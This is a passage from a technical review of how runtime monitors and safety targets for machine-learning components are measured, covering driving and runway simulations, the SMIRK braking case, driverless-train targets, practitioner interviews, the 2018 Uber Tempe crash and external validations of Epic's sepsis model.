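In basic traffic, training the controller from the second to the fifth stage reduced its crashes without the monitor by 42 percent. But the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and the controller and monitor together crashed slightly more often than before. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26 percent less than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more when both had it. Training had mainly removed crashes that the monitor could prevent, like the easy errors in the earlier calculation.

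A developer who measured coverage at the second stage and reused it at the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39 percent too low. The prediction was also below the second stage's rate of 0.154, which would have suggested that the update made the car safer.

Terrosi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 600 runs per traffic level, the margin of error on the 18 percent increase would be about 20 percentage points even if every run ended in a crash, so that increase alone could be due to chance. The average increase over all four levels, 13 percent, is slightly more reliable, with a margin of about 12 points. The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance.

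They also stress that the car was immature. Even at the last stage, it crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in basic traffic. They present the numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size in real cars. The monitor also could not cause an accident in the experiment. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of safe time steps, which at ten steps a second is 144 to 360 an hour. On a road, each might have meant sudden braking in front of another car. With doubled vehicle traffic, the false-alarm rate was twice as high at the fifth stage as at the first, so a more complete simulation might have made the later controllers look worse.

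After each software update, developers therefore have to test function and monitor together again. The new version has to drive the scenarios itself, because old recordings contain only the old controller's mistakes. Developers should then compare the crash rates of the two complete systems, since in this experiment both the controller's crash rate and the reused coverage figure would have led to the wrong conclusion. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would worsen the loss of coverage. That seems likely, because the controller would learn to avoid exactly the situations that the monitor recognises.

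### Monitor rules taken from simulation

He and Schumann first used simulation to find where the network fails, then wrote monitor rules for those conditions. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple controller steers accordingly. A run counts as a success if the aircraft stays within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline.

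The success rate was satisfactory in the morning and highest around noon, but it dropped after 14:00. The developers had trained the network only on images taken at 9:00, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9:00 and 14:30, although this includes half an hour when performance was falling.

He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the lens. One network did well overall but failed when the dirt was in certain parts of the image, and a second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in one of the critical areas, it switches to the second network. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional system takes over. The aircraft therefore does not always have to stop when the monitor rejects an output, so false alarms are less disruptive.

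Many of the rules raise an alarm only after a violation has lasted for some time, because otherwise there would be too many false alarms. One raises an alarm only if the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway and has pointed further right for more than ten seconds. In an earlier conference version, He and Schumann require an image to stay blurred for ten seconds before a switch. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the line drifts more than 4 metres sideways in ten seconds. The coverage calculation has to include such a delay, just as it has to include the two seconds in the driving experiment.

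The rule about the right edge has another weakness, because the position and direction it checks come from the network itself. If the network places the aircraft left of the line when it is really on the right, the rule does not trigger. Satellite navigation could provide a separate check, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified. They do not report what share of failures the monitor catches or how often it raises false alarms, so its detection capability is still unmeasured. They could measure it by repeating the failed runs in their simulator with the monitor switched on, preferably under conditions they had not used to write the rules.

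### Whether simulated failure rates hold in reality

A simulator with easier conditions than reality hides failures, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that this creates false confidence. The survey also notes that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical vehicle. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judge a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing.

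Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the same driving tests at four levels of realism. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks. In the first set-up everything was simulated. In the second the real car moved, but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In the third they inserted virtual obstacles into the real camera and depth images, and in the fourth everything was real. Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and the third set-up reproduced real failures best. Tests with a model car indoors cannot show how large the gap between simulation and reality is for a car on a road, but the result suggests first checking simulated perception, which Liu and colleagues left out of their crash rate.

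A simulation can avoid unrealistic images by replacing the camera and detector with a statistical model of the detector's errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) did this for an automatic braking system in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the system would fail. This approach can work well for testing the function if the model reproduces how errors cluster in time, but it cannot test a monitor that examines images because the simulation produces none.

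Engineers can measure the gap by repeating some simulated scenarios in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robot arms, using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the estimate of the real failure rate is

(failure rate in all simulated scenarios) + (average of real minus simulated result in the repeated scenarios),

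where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. The researchers choose the repeated scenarios at random. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 simulated scenarios fail. Engineers repeat 200 of them on a test track, where 10 fail, including all 4 that failed in simulation. The correction is 6/200, or 3 percentage points, and the estimate is 5 percent. Its margin is about ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.0 from the 200 real trials alone. The simulation helps, but most of the precision still comes from the real trials.

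For rare failures, this correction has the same limits as any other test. If simulation and reality agree in all of 300 randomly chosen scenarios, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the two differ in at most 1 percent of scenarios. If the simulated failure rate is 1 in a million, the rate on the road could still be 1 in 100. Physical tests usually cover far fewer than 300 scenarios. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla in two scenarios on a test track, and it passed all ten runs. Even if those runs had been a random sample, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 percent.

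Engineers learn more from each real run if they compare it with simulation on quantities that every run provides, such as the distance at which the detector first finds an obstacle, the delay before braking and the stopping distance. They should also compare the monitor's alarms, because the gap between simulation and reality can differ for the function and the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues simplified their simulated lidar to save computing time, so the monitor's coverage on a real car could be higher or lower than they measured. An out-of-distribution monitor trained on real photographs might reject simulated images only because they look artificial, and so appear to catch nearly every failure in the simulator, as the runway monitor did in artificial fog.

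## Case studies and interviews: which targets engineers have set and met

Engineers who build a real system have to commit to targets before they know what it will achieve, then use analysis, tests and simulation together to argue that it meets them. Few teams publish the whole argument, and those that do mostly describe research prototypes. The published cases still show where targets come from, and that engineers seldom set targets for monitors.

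### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a requirement on a self-driving car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three performance requirements for the network that finds pedestrians in the camera images:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the network must identify pedestrians on or close to it.
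- The network must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of five images.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50-metre figure is based on the car's braking distance. The car travels at up to 60 kilometres an hour and, when braking comfortably, slows by about 20 kilometres an hour every second, so it would stop in three seconds, within 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake at all. The figure may be a mistake, but it is a cautious one, because it leaves the car 1.5 seconds to spare. It also makes the network's task harder, because people look half as tall at 50 metres as at 25.

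The limit of one miss in five depends on the next component, which ignores changes that last for a single image, so an isolated miss does no harm. Gauerhof and colleagues set no limit on the share of pedestrians that the network may miss altogether.

They tested a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of detection thresholds, was 29 percent for people more than 50 pixels tall and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. Most pedestrians in the videos were very close to the car, so the data are of little use for judging performance at 50 metres. The videos also came from North America and Eastern Europe, although the car's ODD was British roads. The team could not test the limit of one miss in five.

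This is a failure as an assurance case, but a useful one, because the developers learned from the requirements that they needed different videos. With only an average score, they might have tried to improve the network on the same videos.

### SMIRK: an emergency brake with a monitor

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) adapted many of these requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the software, the data and a complete safety case for its learned component. The case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 pieces of evidence. The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight at no more than 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

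The system works as follows:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network.
2. The network reports whether the image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it does, an OOD monitor checks that part of the image. The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
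4. Simple rules reject physically implausible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If no check rejects the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

An alarm from this monitor therefore prevents the car from braking. The monitor can stop "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Its detection capability for missed pedestrians is zero by design, because the system uses it only after the network has reported a pedestrian.

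Borg and colleagues rated both missed pedestrians and ghost braking as potentially fatal. They considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but ghost braking almost uncontrollable because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

#### Where the numbers came from

The four-second limit comes from an earlier research system, and the team checked it against braking distances. At its top speed the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in several requirements.

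The percentage targets have a weaker basis. The network must be right on 93 percent of images within 80 metres, a figure the team took from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They then confirmed in a feasibility analysis, and later in tests, that SMIRK could reach it. Earlier research by Henriksson and colleagues inspired two further limits, of 7 percent for missed pedestrians within 50 metres and 0.1 percent for false detections per image within 80 metres.

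None of these percentages is based on a tolerable accident rate, and the last would be hard to justify that way. If the radar reported objects on a collision course for one minute a day, then at ten images a second the limit would allow an average of 0.6 false detections a day, and each could trigger full braking.

When the team reused the requirement on successive images, it covered three times as long a period. Gauerhof and colleagues used a camera that took 30 images a second, so five images lasted a sixth of a second. At SMIRK's ten images a second, five images last half a second, in which the car can travel almost 10 metres.

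#### What the tests showed

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had never used. The images showed three human figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) as well as cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
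| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but this is doubtful for the last one. Their specification requires that 99 percent of sequences contain no more than one miss, so only 1 percent may contain more, but their evaluation allows 3 percent. Under the original specification, the network passes on its own but fails with the monitor added.

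The monitor has no target of its own, only a requirement that the component reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. However, the limit on false detections implies one. The network alone made 330 false detections within 80 metres, and the limit allows 158, so the monitor had to remove at least 52 percent of them. It removed 307, or 93 percent. The other 23 were real pedestrians with badly placed boxes, for whom braking is the right reaction. The network made more errors on the developers' own test data, so the same limit would have required the monitor to remove 76 percent of the false detections there.

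Counting false detections per image also makes ghost braking look rarer than it is, because 97 percent of the images showed a pedestrian. The 6,172 images without a pedestrian produced 456 false detections over all distances, or about 7 per 100 images. The monitor removed all 456, but the only objects in those images were cubes and pyramids, in 40 simulated scenarios. Borg and colleagues warn that nothing appears in their simulated world unless someone adds it, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would treat a deer or a road sign.

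#### The price of the monitor

With the monitor switched on, the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, because the monitor rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a person. Of these, 2,546 showed the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. None of the three appeared in the training data, but the worker probably looked least like the people who did.

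The effect could be worse in operation than in these counts, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent emergency braking for a person for the rest of the approach. The team also switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

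None of this appeared in the tests of the complete system. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person 20 metres away was running towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hardly slowed before the impact. The network had met its requirement both times, but by then the car had too little room to stop. SMIRK also passed slightly varied versions of the scenarios. Even if all 50 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would show only that the system fails to brake in at most 6 percent of them.

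SMIRK is the most open of these cases, and its openness makes the criticism possible. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may explain why carmakers publish so little work of this kind.

### A function with one safe answer

In 2021, Burton, Kurzidem and other engineers from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Porsche described a simpler function in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*. A classifier uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to detect whether the road is dry. The car uses the result to adjust its suspension, spoiler and other systems to the available grip.

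An earlier version of the classifier had so little influence on the car that ordinary quality management was enough. Porsche wanted to relax the limits on that influence, which made a wrong output more dangerous. The hazard analysis then produced a single safety requirement, that the classifier must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. This requirement is rated ASIL B, the second lowest of four automotive safety levels.

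Only a false "dry" report matters for safety, because a false "not dry" merely makes the car drive more cautiously than it needs to. The designers could therefore treat every doubtful case as "not dry". The system combines samples from several microphones over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it reports "not dry" if the evidence conflicts. SMIRK's designers could not do this, because unnecessary braking and failure to brake can both kill someone.

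The choice of algorithm also helped. During training, the classifier forms a typical sound pattern, or prototype, for each kind of road. In use, it reports "dry" only if a new sound is close enough to the dry prototype. Engineers can check that the prototypes make physical sense. A small change in the sound cannot cause a large change in the result, so the team could justify testing fewer intermediate conditions. They tested only the smallest and largest tyre dimensions.

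Burton and colleagues consider their assurance case convincing, and for this function the reasoning is sound. They acknowledge that the classifier performs poorly on entirely new road surfaces, and that the formula for adapting the dry prototype to current conditions sometimes moves it towards the sound of a wet road. This second weakness makes the dangerous error, classifying a wet road as dry, more likely. To counter such problems, they propose a monitor that estimates uncertainty and detects out-of-distribution inputs while the car is driving, but they do not state its detection capability.

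They publish no error rate either. Their acceptance criteria include a minimum accuracy for each class on every validation dataset, but the paper does not state the value. They say it is an open question what level of statistical performance such a classifier should demonstrate, and they recommend that an independent party examine the argument. An outside reader can therefore judge the design but not how often the classifier labels a wet road as dry.

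### A driverless regional train

Railway engineers have gone further in setting a target for the function but have not yet shown that they can meet it. The German project safe.trAIn studied how a driverless regional train could detect obstacles on the track. The partners developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to *safe train*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

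Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that the project considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate. A demand here is an occasion on which the train needs to detect an obstacle. European railway rules offer three ways to justify such a figure:

- The developer can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning.
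- The developer can estimate the risk explicitly, from how often an event occurs and how severe it is. The 1 percent builds on an analysis of this kind.
- The developer can use a similar system as a reference. Driverless metros are a poor match because they run on protected tracks, so the industry is discussing the human driver instead.

It is difficult to base a target on human drivers. Assuming one human error per 1,000 hours would lead to a demanding target, but Thomas and Conrad also cite research in which drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, which would lead to a lenient one. These two figures and the 1 percent failure probability also measure different things: errors per hour, collisions avoided and obstacles missed. If a train met an obstacle every ten hours, a 1 percent chance of missing each one would mean one failure per 1,000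 hours, the same as the assumed human rate. If it met one every 100 hours, the same 1 percent would mean one failure per 10,000 hours, ten times better than the assumed human rate. And a detector that finds 99 percent of obstacles may still prevent few collisions if the train cannot stop in time.

Better data on drivers are becoming available. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments, covering drivers' reaction times and their distance from the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. Engineers could use such data to compare a detector with a driver under the same conditions instead of relying on a general error rate.

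#### Arguing that the target is met

By the calculation used earlier, 299 independent encounters without a miss would support a limit of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but it is harder to show that simulated encounters are valid evidence of performance in real ones.

The project organised its argument around a list of "AI safety concerns", properties of machine learning that can undermine a conventional safety argument. For each concern, the engineers define checkable requirements, usually with a threshold. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) covers three concerns for the train: wrong labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) explain that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole train is not always clear, so experts have to judge where to set the threshold.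 The 1 percent target therefore does not determine the thresholds that the developers check.

Zeller and Schnitzer also list concerns that the project could not show to be under control. One is the gap between synthetic and real data, which undermines the evidence from the 299 simulated encounters. Another is unreliability in unusual situations, for which the train would need a reliable OOD detector. A third is uncertainty, which the project did not address and which would require reliable monitoring during operation. The safety argument therefore relies on monitors with no established detection capability.

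Two detection channels could make the target easier to reach. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) takes this approach for driverless freight trains and relies on the channels failing independently. If each channel missed 10 percent of obstacles, both would miss only 1 percent. But if both always missed the same 2 percent, such as obstacles in thick fog, and failed independently on the rest, they would together miss 2.7 percent, almost three times the target, even though each still missed 10 percent overall.

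Another railway experiment shows how a check on the function can make things worse. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a network that reads railway signals in a simulator. Without any checks, the train never passed a stop signal, but only because the network kept reporting stop signals that were not there and the train halted at the first one. The researchers then added a checker that could reject the network's detections. Wrongly rejecting a real stop signal could send the train past it, so they tried a version that accepted all reported stop signals. SMIRK's monitor can also wrongly reject a real pedestrian, but it checks only pedestrian detections, so exempting them would make it useless.

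### Derived targets and achievable ones

| Case | Main targets | Origin of the targets | Result | Monitor and its detection capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Identify pedestrians at 50 m; miss at most 1 in 5 images | Braking distance; design of the next component | Log-average miss rate of 29%; limit on images untested | No monitor for the network's errors |
| SMIRK | Miss at most 7% within 50 m; at most 0.1% false detections per image | Guidance example, earlier research, feasibility tests | 3.2% and 0.015% with the monitor | OOD monitor without a target; removed 93% of false detections, cannot catch missed pedestrians |
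| Tyre noise | Never report "dry" on a road that is not dry | Hazard analysis; accuracy threshold unpublished | Unpublished | Proposed, no figure |
| Regional train | Fail on at most 1% of demands | Risk estimation | Concept validated in virtual tests | Needed for the argument, reliability not demonstrated |

Engineers mostly derived distances and times from hazards, because a braking calculation gives these directly. The tyre-noise team also used hazard analysis to determine which error to avoid. The only error rate in these cases that was derived from an estimate of risk is the train's 1 percent, which applies to the detection of an obstacle as a whole, not to single images.

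The SMIRK team had good reason to think it could reach its target percentages. An achievable target is still useful as a minimum for later versions, but it does not reveal changes that make the system more dangerous within the limit. The network alone missed 0.18 percent of pedestrians, about a fortieth of what the target allowed, so the monitor could multiply the misses by eighteen and the system would still pass. Pai's limit for the sign detector is even looser, at 10 percent of images, but Pai derived it from a failure budget and stated the voting rule it depends on.

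### What practitioners find difficult about monitors

Interviews help explain why the last column of the table contains so few numbers. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, which ranged from a start-up to a global telecommunications firm and included a carmaker and a developer of automated driving. The other two were academic researchers with industrial experience. The ten included developers, a requirements engineer, a data scientist and a functional safety manager.

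The researchers sorted the problems with monitors into five groups:

1. Engineers cannot see why the model decides as it does, so they cannot describe how it fails. Sometimes the reason is commercial, because a supplier keeps the details secret.
2. They do not know what a monitor should check. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics and limits, and it was unclear how a model's confidence relates to whether it is right.
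3. They lack guidelines for selecting data. Without a measure of variety, they cannot specify which unusual inputs a monitor should collect for retraining.
4. Monitors need memory and computing time, which are scarce in a car, and can delay the system's reaction. They can also reject correct detections.
5. Safety standards do not suit machine learning. One interviewee pointed out that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software.

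SMIRK illustrates several of these problems. The requirement for its monitor contains no metric, and its loss of correct detections matches one interviewee's remark that a "second opinion" lowers the true positive rate. The first problem hinders the design of a monitor more than its measurement. Engineers can count how many of a black box's failures a monitor catches without knowing what caused them, if they have enough failures for which the right answer is known. But without knowing the causes, it is hard to build a monitor that catches the failures, or to argue that the count will hold under new conditions.

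Because the standards fit conventional software, companies often base the safety argument on a monitor that uses no machine learning. In the most far-reaching complaint, which belongs to the fifth group, a developer of perception systems objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and said that safety should come from the combination of the two.

The formula for the residual hazard rate supports this objection. To reach a residual hazard rate of 1 percent, the monitor needs 99 percent coverage if the developers claim nothing about the model, but only 80 percent if they can show that the model fails on at most 5 percent of inputs. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, and expect this to also allow lighter monitors that interfere less with the model.

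In the four cases above, by contrast, the engineers set requirements for the function but no numerical target for the monitor. With either arrangement, an assessor cannot determine how well the function and monitor perform together.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, and the researchers relied on company contacts to suggest participants. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (2022), a master's thesis by two of the researchers, Malleswaran and Dinakaran, reports similar difficulties, including a trade-off between safety and reliability. The thesis is also based on ten interviews and is part of the same research project, so it probably doesn't confirm the findings independently.

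## Field records and accidents: what poor characterisation leads to

A system in use meets inputs in their natural proportions, so its records could in principle supply the failure rate and detection capability that tests only estimate. But people can count a failure only after discovering that the function was wrong, so field records tend to leave out the failures that nobody noticed.

### Collecting evidence in service

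When a function runs in shadow mode, its failures are natural and harm no one, because engineers only record its outputs. This works well for a function that only observes, such as a pedestrian detector, but less well for one that steers, because a human driver controls the car. If the network would have let the car drift towards the kerb, the driver's steering keeps it away, so the record contains few of the situations that the network's own errors would create. Engineers can also count a monitor's alarms in shadow mode, but they cannot see whether its reaction would have prevented harm.

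After release, operators can track safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with limits. Exceeding a limit casts doubt on a claim in the assurance case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive such indicators by asking what could make each claim in the assurance case false during operation. For the object detector of a self-driving car, their triggers include a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration, images unlike the test data, and 10 percent more missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles than in testing. When a trigger occurs, the operator has to show why the claim still holds or take action, such as lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain environments or grounding the fleet.

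The trigger for missed pedestrians needs a lot of data. Suppose the tests predict four misses per 1,000 miles. Chance alone would then produce five or more misses in 37 percent of 1,000-mile stretches. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a real increase of 10 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 160,000 miles of driving. A fleet soon covers that distance, but the operator also needs a way to learn about the pedestrians the detector missed.

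When engineers don't have the right answers to check a model's outputs against, they often look for drift, a change in the data over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes three kinds. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. In label drift, the mix of the model's outputs changes. Engineers use data drift and label drift as substitutes for measured performance, but neither counts failures. For example, if a detector reports 10 percent fewer pedestrians than last month, there may have been fewer pedestrians, or the detector may be missing more of them.

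Incident reports include only failures that someone noticed and reported. Failures that both the monitor and the people nearby miss are not recorded, which inflates the measured detection capability, just as missed labels do in a test. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 failures and drivers notice 20 of the others, only 80 are recorded, and the monitor's detection rate appears to be 75 percent instead of 60.

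Later images can reveal earlier misses, since a pedestrian whom a car first detects at 20 metres was probably also there at 40. This does not work for a pedestrian whom the car never detects. To find such failures, which might otherwise go unnoticed, the operator can audit a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. If reviewers check 1,000 of 100,000 such inputs and find five missed failures, the estimated total is 500, with a 95 percent interval from about 160 to 1,170.

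### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, gives this timeline based on the car's recorded data.

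| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
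| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors first detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. It would have passed a test that counted any detection as a success. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer determine that she was moving across the road. It also did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

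#### Suppressed braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no warning when it began. Once the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at about 63 kilometres an hour when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

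The recorded speeds suggest that without the delay, the car would still have hit the woman at about 50 kilometres an hour, because the software could increase the deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second. With the limit of 20 that Uber introduced later, the impact speed would have been about 35. The system lost more time before the delay, taking 4.4 seconds from the first detection to recognise the emergency.

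#### The operator as monitor

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and insufficient oversight by the state.

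A natural interpretation of these official findings is that the operator was a monitor whose detection capability Uber had not measured. Uber could at least have estimated how attentive its operators were from camera recordings of them, but supervisors seldom watched these, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Reviewing a random sample of recordings could have shown how common the problem was, which checks prompted by reports cannot do. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing the failures of automation that seldom fails. Improving the function can therefore reduce the detection capability of a human monitor, as it can for a technical one.

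Uber also needed the failure rate for people crossing away from crosswalks and the false-alarm rate of its emergency detection. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way, and their training covered the situation. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Company records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents, but in none of them had a test car hit a pedestrian. If all those trips had been comparable, they would have supported an upper limit of about 6 such collisions per 100,000 trips. But that limit would have applied to the car and its operators together, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

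#### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. It also removed the braking delay, returned to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It restricted the ODD to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and cut its top speed from 72 to 40 kilometres an hour.

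In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The engineers knew this scenario when they changed the software, so the result is evidence that they fixed this case, but it doesn't give a failure rate for others. Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking system during automated driving, which it had done partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

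The most useful result is Uber's report that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, in the form of unnecessary hard braking, at its new, lower top speed. This might not hold at 72 kilometres an hour, but Uber could have run the same comparison before the crash, for example in shadow mode.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Doctors and nurses also look for sepsis themselves, so the model works like a monitor of their judgement. It is most useful when it flags patients they have overlooked, and does so early enough to help.

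Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations but detected only 33 percent of the sepsis cases. Its false-alarm rate was 17 percent, and only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The same number of alerts given at random would have caught 18 percent of the cases. Of the patients with sepsis that the model detected, only 183, or 7 percent of all those with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time.

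In the Michigan team's evaluation, Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Much of the gap comes from the labels. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and removed scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The Michigan definition is better for a tool meant to warn clinicians before they act.

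Other hospitals obtained very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert at some point in 41 percent of the visits with sepsis, but that figure greatly overstates its coverage, because its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 15 percent and the median warning time was zero.

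#### A new version, retrained at each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

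| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

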